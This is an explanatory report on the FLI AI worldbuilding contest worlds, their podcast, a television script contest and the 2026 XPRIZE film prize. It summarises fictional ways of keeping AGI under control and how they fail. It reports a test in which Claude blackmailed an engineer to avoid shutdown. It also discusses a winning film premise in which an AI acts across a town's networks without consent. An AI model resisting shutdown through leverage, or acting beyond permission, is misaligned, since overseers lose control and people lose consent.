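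In the story, developers first give their AIs a "death drive", a strong wish to shut down that people have to keep counteracting. If an AI escapes, nobody counteracts the wish and the AI destroys itself. One AI misjudges which systems are part of itself and destroys similar ones too. Later generations are ashamed of the method because some of the AIs may have been able to suffer. Mark L. told the Future of Life Institute repeatedly that nobody should try it. He included it because frightened people might adopt the first solution that seemed to work, and because he wanted to show that a mind need not fear death.

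Developers then build each AI as a "parliament" of simpler subsystems that compete for control. The subsystems run on chips that prevent them from copying or altering themselves, so none can easily take over. Several such AIs advise each person, and they notice and punish any adviser that starts to grab resources. Mark L. admitted he had no good answer to what would happen if one subsystem became slightly smarter than the others and took over their goals. A group of advisers could also go wrong together, especially if they had all learned from similar data.

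Each human stays at the centre of a group of AIs, so power is widely spread. These AI advisers share anonymous reviews of everything their owners buy, which makes advertising pointless and ends the ad-funded internet. They also help small companies compete with giants, since good products quickly become known.

In this world, basic income comes about through corporate greed, as large companies find that poor customers have no money left and each lobbies for a payment to everyone that it expects to cost its rivals more. Mark L. gave the example of a company that makes up 20% of the economy but expects to receive 40% of what people spend from the payment. If the payment costs $1 trillion, the company contributes $200 billion and gets back $400 billion in sales. But it would gain only if it kept more than half of that revenue after paying its costs. Few companies are that profitable, so the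 scheme may also need some public pressure.

People in this world mostly try to impress a circle of 20 to 100 friends, since they cannot compete with AI globally. Some become so absorbed in AI-made shows that they develop "art paralysis syndrome". An ascetic movement rejects such entertainment, and some members take a treatment that removes their sex drive.

The advisers can also cause discrimination that nobody notices. Mark L. imagined someone who eats garlic at lunch. Each friend's adviser calculates a 1% chance of an unpleasant meeting and suggests seeing somebody else. Each suggestion is reasonable, but together they leave the person alone for the afternoon without knowing why. Mark L. also said that creating beings to serve people raised moral problems that his team had not really explored.

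### How the teams worked

Most teams began with friends or colleagues. Mani brought the Cambridge researchers together after several of them had thought of entering alone or in smaller groups. At first the members mostly worked on their own parts, and they enjoyed talking at their meetings so much that they made little progress for a long time. The approaching deadline finally made them write their ideas down, and later they had to make the pieces fit together. Shevlin thought this made the world more realistic, because seven authors with different opinions could not produce one tidy story.

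Mani found it hard at first to be optimistic. She and her colleagues study risks for a living, and some of them had rarely tried to imagine AI going well. They held back for much of the process before they relaxed. Their professional caution may explain why they wrote about surveillance and dissent in a world they meant to be appealing.

The Bristol team chose members partly for their skills. Tashi Namgyal, who found the contest, worked in the same laboratory as Hanschke and Czech. They invited Lechelt, who studies creative uses of data, and Nicol Ogston, a civil servant, because they needed someone who knew politics. Namgyal and Hanschke wrote that the group deliberately considered areas that use little technology, such as art and religion. Ogston devised the virtual war space, and Czech had to ask him to explain it before the podcast. Specialists can give a world more depth, but their teammates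 may not know the subject well enough to find the mistakes.

Wagner entered after writing such long defences of the contest that he felt he could have filled in the form instead. He asked Oatley to write the stories because his own would have sounded just like his answers. His wife helped with the artwork, but he left her off the entry because he did not want the couple to take two shares of the prize, which he put at about $10,000 instead of $5,000. A $5,000 share means that the team of three received $15,000 for second place, halfway between the prizes for a solo entrant and a team of five.

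Mark L. wrote both stories before he and Natalia C. worked out the timeline. He then showed everything to the members of their weekly art club and removed the parts they found least plausible. Whitaker's team worked on its timeline until the day before the deadline, partly because its members wanted to include events outside the West, which took them more effort to think of.

### Which worlds strain the ground rules

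The Future of Life Institute required a steady balance between the US, the EU and China. "To Light" and "Core Central" come closest to breaking this rule, because in each a single AI system helps govern all three. The Cambridge team ended its timeline just before the vote on a world government, so the separate powers still formally exist. "Hall of Mirrors" also strains the rule, because the US government has lost most of its ability to act and the dollar has collapsed.

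"Hall of Mirrors" also comes closest to breaking the rule against dystopias. Many of its people are trapped in worlds that AI has made for them, and everyone could die if Siren escaped. "Peace Through Prophecy" contains a crisis that nearly becomes a major war, and its treaty suppresses much of the AI that FLI wanted to see transforming every sector. "AI for the People" follows the rules more closely but stretches the plausibility that FLI required, especially when Bornfree suggests that people might communicate with mushrooms and "maybe even the wind". The other three worlds fit the rules more easily, and "Digital Nations" focuses most on the rise of Africa.

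The judges gave a prize to a world whose own author expected it to collapse, although Wagner had worried that only respectable scenarios could win. Vassar's team still censored itself. Vassar wanted to include a rigged American election in 2032 that makes a comedian president, but he left it out because Franklin seemed to find it too political.

Wagner also thought that most finalists had been too relaxed about alignment. This is less true of the eight winners. Wagner, Yass and Vassar all treated advanced AI as dangerous unless people took drastic measures, and Burden and Mark L. openly discussed how their methods could fail. "Digital Nations" and "AI for the People" fit his criticism better, because each depends on a hopeful assumption about what AIs will want. The table shows how all eight winners answered two of FLI's prompts.

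| World and prize | How AGI stayed safe | One system or many? |
|---|---|---|
| "To Light" (first) | Researchers get an AI to reveal the disaster it expects to cause, which persuades the major powers to inspect AI projects and build safe AGI together | One, which later spreads across the world |
| "Core Central" (second) | Designers read the AGI's intentions before it acts, and a UN agency watches for drift | One, divided into many partly independent cores |
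| "Peace Through Prophecy" (second) | Governments keep the most advanced AIs in closed laboratories and control the supply of chips | Several, under international control |
| "Hall of Mirrors" (third) | DeepMind quarantines the only AGI and screens everyone who comes near it | One AGI with almost no influence, alongside many narrower systems |
| "Crossing Points" (third) | High costs keep AGI out of most people's hands, and a UN consortium regulates it | Several, mainly serving governments and companies |
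| "Digital Nations" (third) | People raise AIs in nurseries, with freedom to argue and make mistakes | Many |
| "AI for the People" (third) | AIs live in human bodies, which gives them a stake in human survival | Many implants, linked to shared servers in orbit |
| "Computing Counsel" (third) | Subsystems compete inside each AI, and each person's AI advisers supervise one another | Many |

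## The podcast and the television script contest that followed

When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the worldbuilding contest, it hoped that screenwriters and publishers might bring the worlds to people who would never read a contest entry. In May 2022, before the judges had ranked the finalists, a programme at the University of Southern California (USC) opened a television script contest with FLI as a partner. The following year, FLI turned the winning worlds into a podcast, "Imagine A World". It had less success with publishers. *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, FLI's later overview of its projects, lists the podcast and the script contest but no book of the contest's stories.

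### How "Imagine A World" worked

The Future of Life Institute made eight podcast episodes, one for each world that had won first, second or third prize. It released two on 5 September 2023 and then one a week until 17 October. Each lasts between 51 and 64 minutes, and together they run for nearly eight hours. Guillaume Riesen hosted the series and interviewed at least one member of each team.

FLI titled every episode with a question, such as "What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?" Newcomers can understand a question like that without knowing about the contest, but it draws attention to only one of the dozens of inventions in a worldbuild. FLI named the episode about "To Light" after life extension that lets "some people" live forever. In Yass's world, everyone can have the treatment, and he cared most about his plan for inspecting AI. None of the eight titles is about how people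 kept AGI safe.

A typical episode opens with a clip of a guest from later in the interview. A recorded explanation of the contest follows, with a disclaimer that the ideas are not FLI's own positions. Riesen then introduces the world and its authors and asks how they came to work together. In the first episode, this took about eleven minutes. Riesen then asked Wagner for a "10,000-foot view" of the world's history, and Wagner summarised 23 years in three acts. Riesen went through the inventions in turn, asking how each would work and often raising an objection. Later in the hour, Wagner and Oatley discussed novels that had influenced them, including Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*. Each episode's notes link to the full entry and to background reading.

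An hour of talk at an ordinary pace contains about 9,000 words, more than all the stories and answers in an entry, so the podcast gave teams their best chance to discuss what might go wrong. Burden's doubts about reading an AI's intentions and Vassar's estimate that his society would probably collapse come from these interviews. FLI was open about such doubts. It began the first episode with Wagner's remark that he was "coming out from a position of doubt" and used the same remark in the trailer, *Coming Soon*, which also introduced the series as being "about hope".

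### Why FLI endorsed none of the worlds

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) repeated its disclaimer in the trailer, the recordings and the episode notes. In the notes to the trailer, *New*, it explained that it wanted to "grow the conversation about what futures people get excited about". It said listeners might love some of the worlds and not want to live in others, and invited them to say what they would prefer.

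FLI would have struggled to endorse all eight futures because they contradict one another. "Core Central" gives every government the same AGI, while the treaty in "Peace Through Prophecy" keeps the most advanced systems in closed laboratories. FLI also lobbies governments, which might have mistaken a fictional treaty for one of its proposals. A guest on the "Core Central" episode gave another reason to present several futures. He thought optimism had a bad name among some people because it usually came as a single vision, and he wanted "more pluralistic visions" of how AI could improve the world.

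The disclaimer could not make FLI neutral, because its judges had given these eight worlds the top prizes in a contest for plausible and aspirational futures. A listener could reasonably assume that FLI thought well of them. FLI also knows far more about AI safety than most listeners do, and it could have told them which of the eight safety plans its own experts found weakest. Because it tried to stay neutral, listeners had to rely on Riesen's questions and the guests' candour instead.

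Wagner repeated FLI's disclaimer in *FLI podcast series Imagine A World* (2023), his guide to the first half of the series for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, but added that he was "totally endorsing one idea, namely my own!"

### Who heard it

Little public data exists on the podcast's audience. On Zencastr, a podcast platform, the first episode had 275 plays on the Future of Life Institute's main channel more than a year after its release. The institute also gave the series its own channel, where the episode about the first-prize world had 78 plays after two years and the trailer had 15.

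These numbers are small, but they cover only one platform. FLI also released the series on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, where most people listen to podcasts, so the total audience was probably larger. Without figures from those platforms, nobody outside FLI can tell whether the total was a few thousand people or many more.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wanted to reach beyond its existing circle, but it promised the new series first to subscribers of its main podcast. Wagner's guide went to effective altruists, another group FLI already knew well. FLI did approach writers directly in the notes to the first episode, offering them scientific advice and help in seeing the "narrative potential" of new technologies. It left this offer out of the notes to the other seven episodes.

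### A contest for television pilots

By then FLI had already worked with Hollywood, Health & Society (HH&S), a programme at USC's Norman Lear Center that gives film and television makers free expert advice on health, safety and security. On 8 June 2022, Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky, who led FLI's work against autonomous weapons, joined the producer and screenwriter Keith Eisner on an HH&S panel called "From Slaughterbots to Utopias". Jones wrote in FLI's newsletter that Hollywood writers were also keen to excite audiences about the future "rather than just depressing them all the time".

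HH&S had opened its Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest two weeks earlier, in partnership with FLI and the Writers Guild of America East, a union for screenwriters. Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) asked for the pilot of a new television series about a future in which people would want to live. Scripts could be comedies or dramas, for episodes of 30 or 60 minutes. Writers also had to send a logline, or one-sentence summary, and a short treatment introducing the main characters and explaining how the premise would develop over a few episodes. Entry was free.

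HH&S required four themes in every script:

- racial equity
- efforts to limit climate change or adapt to it
- progress towards peace
- a beneficial use of AI

The story had to take place between 2045 and 2100. HH&S told writers that the research, policies and grassroots efforts needed for such a world already existed, and it ruled out an "unrealistic utopia". In FLI's premise, by contrast, AGI had done much to transform the world. A Blue Sky writer could leave AGI out and meet the AI requirement with, say, software that helps a doctor spot a disease. With four themes to cover, many writers probably gave AI a supporting role.

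HH&S also told writers to look at the worlds of FLI's finalists for inspiration, but did not require them to use those worlds. This was the most direct attempt anyone made to bring the worlds to screenwriters. HH&S later extended the deadline from 1 August to 5 August, which gave writers a little over ten weeks, compared with fifteen for the worldbuilding contest.

Experienced television writers and producers first read the nearly 100 scripts submitted and judged the writing in those that covered all four themes. Experts on the themes then scored the remaining scripts. The expert round improved on FLI's contest, where the judges' expertise was unclear. But the order of the rounds favoured craft, so a script with an original plan for governing AI but clumsy dialogue would probably never have reached an AI expert.

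### The finalists

Hollywood, Health & Society's *2022 Sentinel Awards* describes the ceremony on 25 October 2022 where HH&S named five finalists. HH&S gives these awards every year to television that informs viewers about health and social issues, and that year it honoured an episode of the Amazon comedy *Upload* for its treatment of AI. The finalists were therefore invited to an event full of people who make television. The entertainment site Bionic Buzz interviewed one finalist, Marcella Guerriero, along with actors and writers from the honoured shows.

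In its announcement, Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) gave the following titles.

| Series | Episode | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| *A Bright World According to Beto* | "The Start of It All" | Gabriele Almon |
| *Ancestral Dreaming* | "Eden Dreams" | Marcella Guerriero |
| *Inflection Points* | "Confront Nature" | Peter Andrews |
| *Merryville* | "Love and Light" | Oriana Schwindt |
| *The Things We Harvest* | Pilot | Nathan Patton |

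HH&S described the five as a half-hour comedy-drama, an action-adventure, a young adult drama, a political thriller and a "solar punk" story (science fiction about green, hopeful futures), but did not say which title belonged to which genre. FLI had hoped to meet people like the writers, whose combined experience included pilots for Fox and Amazon Studios, speechwriting, scientific consulting, cartooning and work as a first responder.

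HH&S did not release the plots of the four scripts that missed the grand prize, so the role of AI in them is hard to judge. Each had to include at least one beneficial use of AI, and each had passed the experts' round. Their titles include references to an Eden, a harvest and a confrontation with nature. This suggests that the scripts focus more on nature than on machines, but titles are weak evidence of content.

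Each finalist received a $7,500 fellowship, a mentor and advice from experts on revising the script. After another round of judging, Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) announced on 10 April 2023 that Schwindt had won the $20,000 grand prize. Including her fellowship, she received $27,500, more than FLI's first prize for a solo entrant.

*Merryville* is a murder mystery set in a small utopian town in Pennsylvania that has been a model of peace, prosperity and sustainability for 50 years. Blue Sky stories could take place no later than 2100, so that period must have begun by 2050. If it began after the contest, the murder happens in the 2070s or later.

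Schwindt was a journalist and podcast host who had trained in the Warner Bros. television writers' workshop. She called herself an "inveterate doomer and writer of dystopia" who wanted the challenge of imagining a better world. The judges praised her for combining "a successful new world order" with a detective thriller. Her mentor was Neal Baer, a producer who had worked on *ER* and *Designated Survivor*, and she called his suggestions crucial to her win. The result may therefore have depended on the finalists' mentors as well as their scripts.

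AI does not appear in the premise that HH&S published. Schwindt had to include some helpful AI to qualify, and it might run the town or help catch the murderer, but neither HH&S nor Baer mentioned such a role. Baer praised the script for showing how much good technology could do. The winner of FLI's contest, by contrast, made the danger of AI the central problem of his history.

### The grant and the question of production

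FLI also gave USC a grant of $170,000 for HH&S, according to FLI's *University of Southern California* (2023). FLI's *2022 Grants* dates the grant to the year of the contest. The grant was for educating people about the risks of nuclear weapons and of irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and for encouraging positive visions of a future with responsible AI development.

The $170,000 grant was therefore not a budget for the script contest, or for filming a script. HH&S offered $57,500 in prizes, equal to about a third of the grant, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, also sponsored the contest. FLI mentioned its role in the contest separately from the grant's purposes and did not say how much of the prize money it had provided. Two of the grant's three purposes concerned danger, so FLI was still funding warnings through a partnership known for hopeful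 television.

There is no public sign that anyone has produced any of the five scripts. HH&S did not announce a buyer, a studio or a broadcaster when it awarded the grand prize. FLI's overview of its projects, which covers work up to August 2025, describes the script contest but mentions no resulting series. A studio might have bought a script without announcing it.

This is normal for a pilot script, since studios buy many more than they film, and HH&S never promised production. It offered writers money, expert advice and a mentor with industry contacts. A writer can use a prize-winning script as a sample when applying for other work, and may reuse some of its ideas there. But an unfilmed script reaches only judges, mentors and perhaps a few producers, whereas even the podcast was available to anyone. The organisers of the 2026 film prize addressed this by asking for finished films and offering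 money for production.

### From a world to a script

Writers working from the same hope for a better future had to produce very different things for the two contests.

| | Worldbuilding contest | Blue Sky contest |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the story | 2045 | Any year from 2045 to 2100 |
| AI | AGI for at least five years | At least one beneficial use of AI |
| How the world got there | Two events and one data point for every year | Viewers learn it during the story |
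| Fiction | Two stories of up to 1,000 words each | A pilot of 30 or 60 minutes |
| Other writing | Answers to set questions | A logline and a short treatment |
| First prize for one person | $20,000 | $20,000, plus a $7,500 fellowship |

The greatest loss was the timeline showing how the world got from the present to the imagined future. HH&S asked only that "along the way we must learn how we got here", which a screenwriter could satisfy with a single conversation. The later dates also made this history easier to skip, since a Blue Sky writer could have up to 78 years in which to change almost everything offscreen.

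Without dates and figures, readers can no longer check the path for gaps. HH&S also did not ask writers how people had avoided an arms race or kept AI safe. A script could therefore assume that alignment had been easy without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo had worried about this kind of "easy mode", and here it is even harder to detect.

In exchange, the writer had much more room to write about people. A one-hour pilot usually runs to about 60 pages, enough to show far more of the everyday details that Aguirre wanted from fiction. But a television series also needs conflict that can last for a season. HH&S wanted to know what would happen in later episodes, while FLI's entrants could stop after describing a pleasant day in 2045. When HH&S announced the finalists, it promised "plenty of drama and conflicting forces".

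The earlier invented example of Amina, the data-centre inspector, shows how this changes a world. In the worldbuild, her author had to explain why three rival powers agreed to the inspections. In a pilot, Amina can remind a trainee how close the world came to disaster in 2032, and the audience needs no further explanation. Suppose she then finds a hall using twice the electricity its operator declared. If she reports it and the agency fixes the problem by evening, the treaty has worked, but the story ends there. The writer will therefore want the operator to have a friend in government, or the previous inspector to turn up dead. Either choice improves the series, but viewers then spend the season watching the treaty fail.

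Conflict also helps a hopeful story. Aguirre and Kokotajlo had agreed that the most interesting good futures come from what people do, not from luck, and drama is about people doing difficult things. But the characters in a Blue Sky pilot solve the problems of their own time, decades after other people made the important decisions about AI. The audience doesn't see them make those decisions unless the writer uses flashbacks.

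Schwindt neatly combined a good world with a strong plot by using a detective, who has to ask how a place works, so viewers can learn the history of *Merryville* without a lecture. She also limited the utopia to one Pennsylvania town, which is easier to believe in than a peaceful planet but cannot show how the US and China would avoid a war over AI. She said it had been a joy "to solve society's problems—and then introduce an entirely new set of them!"

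The motive for the murder determines how hopeful the series would be. If a jealous neighbour did it, the town can still be a good place, as a real town can after a murder. If the killer was protecting a secret that the town's peace depends on, the series becomes the familiar story of a utopia with a catch.

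## The 2026 XPRIZE for optimistic science fiction films

Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, created the Future Vision XPRIZE to turn one hopeful idea into a feature film. He had launched the XPRIZE Foundation in 1996 with a $10 million competition for private spaceflight. Between 9 March and 15 August 2026, anyone in the world could enter a trailer or short film of up to three minutes, and the winner would get $2.5 million towards making the full film. People submitted more than 2,500 entries, about 17 times as many as FLI received in 2022. However, entering took much less work than FLI's contest, and entrants did not have to explain how their good future came about.

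### Why Diamandis wanted hopeful films

Diamandis watched *Star Trek* as a child and told TechCrunch that it had motivated everything he has achieved since. He liked its picture of people and technology working together. He complained that technology always causes the disaster in *Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror*. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted his challenge to name one positive film about technology.

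Films in which technology helps people are easier to find than Diamandis implied. In *The Martian*, a stranded astronaut survives through botany and engineering. Its author, Andy Weir, joined an XPRIZE advisory council of science fiction writers, according to Discover's *XPRIZE Enlists Science Fiction Advisors to Dream Bigger* (2017). But helpful AI is harder to find on screen than helpful engineering, and fear of AI was a large part of Diamandis's case. In Observer's *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative* (2026), he predicted that this fear would lead to "social unrest at a significant level". He wanted hopeful films to turn public attitudes away from fear and backlash.

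Much of the fear he described is about work. He told TechCrunch that people wonder whether they and their children will have jobs. The prize opened shortly after the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people, with its chief executive citing AI tools. People who worry for that reason did not get the idea from *Terminator*. A film could reassure them by showing how people in its world earn a living or share the wealth, but a beautiful city full of robots would not address their worry.

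Diamandis later gave another reason, which concerns AI systems themselves. A language model learns to continue a text the way similar texts continue. If it was trained on thousands of stories in which an AI fights for survival, it may act out that role when somebody threatens to switch it off. Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood* gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which blackmailed an engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers traced the behaviour to Claude's training data. Diamandis hoped that a large body of optimistic science fiction would give AI a different future to learn from.

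The mechanism is plausible, but a film contest is a weak way to use it. If 2,500 entrants all used their full allowance, they produced 125 hours of film and 30,000 pages of written material, while developers train large models on trillions of words. A developer who wanted more hopeful stories in the training data could have a model write millions of them.

### The money

Diamandis told TechCrunch that about 15 members of Abundance, a community of chief executives he mentors, contributed nearly half the prize money. Other individual donors included the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, the actor Seth Green and Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Rod Roddenberry, whose father created Star Trek, was the first person Diamandis approached.

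The business software company Salesforce was the main sponsor and hosted the entrants' community on Slack, its messaging service. The investment firm ARK Invest and the games company Xsolla also sponsored the prize. Google and the production company Range Media Partners took part through 100 ZEROS, their joint programme for films about technology. Range would help develop and produce the winning film, and Google would supply creative technology. In its call for entries, Google encouraged film-makers to use AI tools such as Flow, its program for making videos.

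| Award | Number | Amount each |
|---|---|---|
| Production funding for the winner | 1 | $2,500,000 |
| Cash for the winner | 1 | $100,000 |
| Runners-up | 4 | $100,000 |
| Finalists | 10 | $10,000 |
| Audience award | 1 | $50,000 |

These awards total $3.15 million, but the organisers advertised a competition worth more than $3.5 million. At the launch they promised $500,000 in extra prizes to be announced later, and the last two rows of the table account for only $150,000 of that.

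Mega (2026), in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*, described the production money as an equity investment, which gives whoever provides it a share in the film and anything it earns. Mega also reported that the winner's $100,000 was for developing the screenplay, whereas XPRIZE had called it a cash prize. The winner's project was expected to raise a further $5 million to $10 million from the public through Republic Film, a crowdfunding service whose investors may share in the profits. If it raises that much, the prize will cover between a fifth and a third of the budget.

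### A brief without a history

XPRIZE asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future". Entrants submitted a film, which could use live action, animation, AI or a mixture, and a treatment of up to 12 pages, including a cover sheet with a one-sentence summary, a synopsis and a personal statement. In its announcements of the prize and the judges, XPRIZE listed no judging criteria beyond this brief and did not say how much the treatment counted. In *Future Vision XPRIZE*, a guide to the entries, the innovation speaker Kelley (2026) interpreted the task as showing people who face real danger and find a way through it. That would rule out a perfect society, as FLI and Hollywood, Health & Society had also done.

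The brief left almost everything else open. FLI's entrants had to accept seven facts about 2045, account for every year before it and explain how AGI had stayed safe. XPRIZE set no date and did not require films to include AI. A film-maker could submit a story about clean oceans in 2300 without explaining who had cleaned them, or include a superintelligence without explaining how people had kept it under control.

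A careful entrant had room for a full history. At 400 words a page, the eleven pages after the cover sheet hold about 4,400 words, not far below the 5,750 that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) allowed for stories and answers. But entrants had no reason to think a full history would help, because the public would judge the film anyway, and the usual purpose of a trailer is to make people want answers that they have to buy a ticket to get. A trailer about Amina, the data-centre inspector in the earlier example, would show the humming hall and her hand on the telephone, then cut to the title. On its contest page, FLI called its entries "detailed roadmaps". A trailer can make a future look attractive much faster than a roadmap can, but it doesn't let viewers check how the world would get there.

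The open brief did have the advantage of freeing film-makers from rules like FLI's, which critics of the 2022 contest had said no believable world could fully satisfy. A film-maker in 2026 could choose the strange, distant future that Czynski considered more honest, or a modest one without AGI.

### XPRIZE's earlier contests

XPRIZE announced that it was applying its model to storytelling "for the first time". It had never offered this much money for a story, but it had run smaller contests. Discover reported that in 2017 XPRIZE asked for optimistic short stories about passengers on a flight from Tokyo to San Francisco who land 20 years in the future. XPRIZE (2024) announced the winners of a competition for visions of 2050 in any medium, including music and video.

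The closest precedent was a short film competition on the future economy, which XPRIZE was organising alongside a World Economic Forum project, Positive AI Economic Futures (Russell and Bouée, 2020, *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*). Stuart Russell is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Charles-Edouard Bouée was an adviser at the consultancy Roland Berger. Their project assumed that AI will eventually do most of what people now call work. They feared that people might live comfortably but only as passengers, as on a cruise ship. They wanted film-makers to address people's hopes and fears about such an economy.

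That was a narrower and harder task than the one in 2026, and the experts in the project's workshops could not agree on an answer. Russell and Susskind (2021), in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, summarised the views of more than 150 participants. Some wanted a basic income so that people could volunteer, explore and improve themselves. Others saw a basic income as an admission that most people have nothing of economic value to offer, and preferred an economy of therapists, tutors and coaches. The six resulting visions also conflict. In one, AI makes the world economy ten times larger and everyone shares the gains, while in another, society decides against excessive automation. Russell and Susskind did not mention the films.

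### From 2,500 entries to five

Eleven days after the launch, Diamandis had about 1,000 applicants and thought he might get 10,000. The contest ended up with about 2,500 entries. Range, XPRIZE and Google chose 50 films in the first cut, or about 2% of the entries, whereas one team in seven had reached FLI's final.

Kelley was inviting readers to vote on the 50 films at the end of August, about two weeks after the deadline. A small team could watch 125 hours of film in that time, and many entries must have arrived earlier. Reading thousands of treatments would have taken far longer, so the first cut was probably based mostly on the films.

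The public voted for a separate prize, the SPECS Audience Choice Award, by pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two films, picks the better one, and then gets another pair. Fifty films make 1,225 possible pairs, but no voter has to judge every pair, because a computer can combine voters' choices into one ranking. A common method gives each film a strength and assumes that its chance of beating another film depends on the ratio of their strengths. For example, if viewers prefer film A to film B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and if they prefer B to film C two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 6 to 1, or a chance of about 86%, that a viewer would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared the two.

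Pairwise voting suits a contest like this because a viewer can choose between two trailers in six minutes, while watching all 50 would take up to two and a half hours. It can also reduce the advantage of a film-maker with many followers. If the website picks the pairs, a fan who comes to support one film has to judge many others before it appears. FLI didn't have this protection in 2022, when finalists sent their own supporters to the feedback forms.

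The plan for the last stage seems to have changed. TechCrunch reported that a handful of entrants would receive money to make a ten-minute film, and that the judges would choose the winner from those films. XPRIZE's announcements instead describe finalists presenting their ideas on stage. There were less than four weeks between the public vote and the final, which would have been very little time to make a ten-minute film. The longer films would have given the judges a better idea of whether each story could fill a feature.

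The final took place on 25 September at Moonshots Live, a one-day event in Los Angeles for about 1,500 film-makers, investors and entrepreneurs. XPRIZE (2026), the foundation's August announcement, listed four judges: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, Google's Mira Lane and Rod Roddenberry. John Zissimos, the chief brand and creative officer of Salesforce, had joined them by the night of the final.

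### Complaints and sponsors' interests

At some point before the final, people complained about the judging and about the content of some of the videos. XPRIZE replied in a note on its launch page that a partner was managing the review of entries and that XPRIZE had "not been directly involved in judging to date", but would take an active role in the final phases. It also removed from its YouTube playlist videos that it considered inconsistent with its values. In the note, XPRIZE does not describe the videos or specify the complaints about the judging.

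The answer addressed the videos better than the judging. Entrants had seen the XPRIZE name on the competition and could reasonably have expected XPRIZE to judge it. If Kelley's account of the first cut is also right, XPRIZE was involved by the time the organisers chose the 50 films.

XPRIZE's reply did not address the backers' own interest in the result. Google sells AI models and video tools, Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, and Horowitz's firm invests in AI companies. All three are likely to do better if the public welcomes AI, and a backlash could bring stricter laws or fewer customers. Cathie Wood, who runs ARK Invest, said the competition asked film-makers to "show us the upside of technologically enabled disruptive innovation". Diamandis was also open about wanting to change minds, calling the prize "an intentional cultural intervention" in an announcement reproduced by the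 newsletter eleprocon.

A sponsor's interest can affect which hopeful stories get funded. It does not make those stories false, and Star Trek also had to please advertisers. In "Peace Through Prophecy", one of FLI's second-prize worlds, life is good partly because governments lock up the most advanced AI and suppress powerful systems everywhere else. A film of that world would fit XPRIZE's brief, but it would also show the public a happy future in which companies like Google cannot sell their best products.

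Google would have had a say on such a film twice, since it helped to choose the top 50 and one of its vice presidents was a judge. Three of the five final judges came from Google, Salesforce or the prize's donors, counting Roddenberry, whom XPRIZE thanked for his financial support. Lane, though a company employee, may have been the judge best prepared to ask hard questions about AI, having earlier founded an ethics group at Microsoft. None of this proves that the panel favoured anyone, but the organisers could have avoided the suspicion by keeping sponsors off the panel or by publishing the criteria and scores.

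Diamandis did not discuss the conflict of interest in his launch interviews with Quiroz-Gutierrez, Observer and TechCrunch. His case for the prize suggests he would answer that people need hope and that there are already plenty of frightening films. That is a good reason to pay for hopeful films, but it doesn't explain why AI companies should help pick them. FLI had an agenda too, but it did not sell AI, and it required even the most enthusiastic entrants to explain in a questionnaire how things might have gone wrong.

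### "The Gifted"

The judges gave the grand prize to *The Gifted*, a trailer by the independent film-maker Jeff Synthesized. It also won the audience award. Synthesized had previously won $2,000 for second place in a smaller film competition run by OSV.

Its hero is an 11-year-old boy whose mother has died. He tries to rebuild her as an AI from what she left behind, including her texts, diary and recordings of her voice. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, the AI emerges across the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community". Mega wrote only that the AI begins to affect the world in unexpected ways.

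People probably liked the story because it needs no explanation of treaties or computing power, and people who have kept a dead relative's voicemail will understand the boy. It also raises practical questions through one person's life, as Aguirre hoped fiction would, such as who owns a dead woman's messages, whether she would have agreed to this, and whether her son will ever accept her death if she can still answer him.

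The premise is much less comforting as an account of how AI could go well. A boy has built a system that spreads through a town's networks and acts on people's behalf, apparently without asking them. Yass, who won FLI's contest, treated a system that nobody can switch off as the central danger. In this story, the town is safe because the AI is kind, and the AI is kind because the boy made it out of love. This is the "easy mode" that Kokotajlo warned about, and a horror film could begin the same way. An AI that learned from this story, as Diamandis hopes, might pick up the mother's kindness, but it might also learn that it doesn't have to ask permission to help people.

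The feature may deal with all this. A two-hour film will need a conflict, and the obvious one is the neighbours finding out who has been looking after them.

The runners-up were *Nobody Dies on Mars*, *Thorne Protocol*, *Senti* and *Slingshot*. Mega gave only their titles. At least two suggest space travel, which would fit a prize inspired by Star Trek.

### Human-driven and made with AI

At the launch, Diamandis said he did not want AI to write a script and turn it into a film "without a human in the loop". Quiroz-Gutierrez took this to mean that the films must be human, not driven by AI. Six months later, Mega's headline called the winner "AI-made".

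The two statements are compatible. Diamandis objected to films with no person behind them, and a single person developed *The Gifted* from what Google's announcement called a deeply personal story. According to Observer, entrants could use AI for anything except writing their scripts, so a person could write the story and have AI generate every picture and voice.

Banning AI scripts is sensible if the aim is to find somebody with a vision, but the ban is almost impossible to enforce. A judge can often tell that AI made a picture, but it is much harder to tell that AI wrote a script once a person has edited it. The ban appears in Observer's report but not in XPRIZE's launch announcement, which allowed "any production tools". Neither Mega nor the summary of Google's announcement explains how the organisers checked who had written the scripts.

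AI tools also changed who could compete. In 2022, several people hesitated to enter FLI's contest because they could not draw or film, but by 2026 one person could make a trailer that beat 2,500 others. Mega said the result raised questions about authorship and about what work would remain for human film-makers. These questions are awkward for a prize meant to calm fears about AI and jobs, because a trailer like this would once have employed actors and a camera crew.

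## What the organisers concluded and what the contests changed

The Future Vision XPRIZE picked its winner only in September 2026, so nobody can yet say what it has changed. FLI announced its winners more than four years ago, in the summer of 2022.

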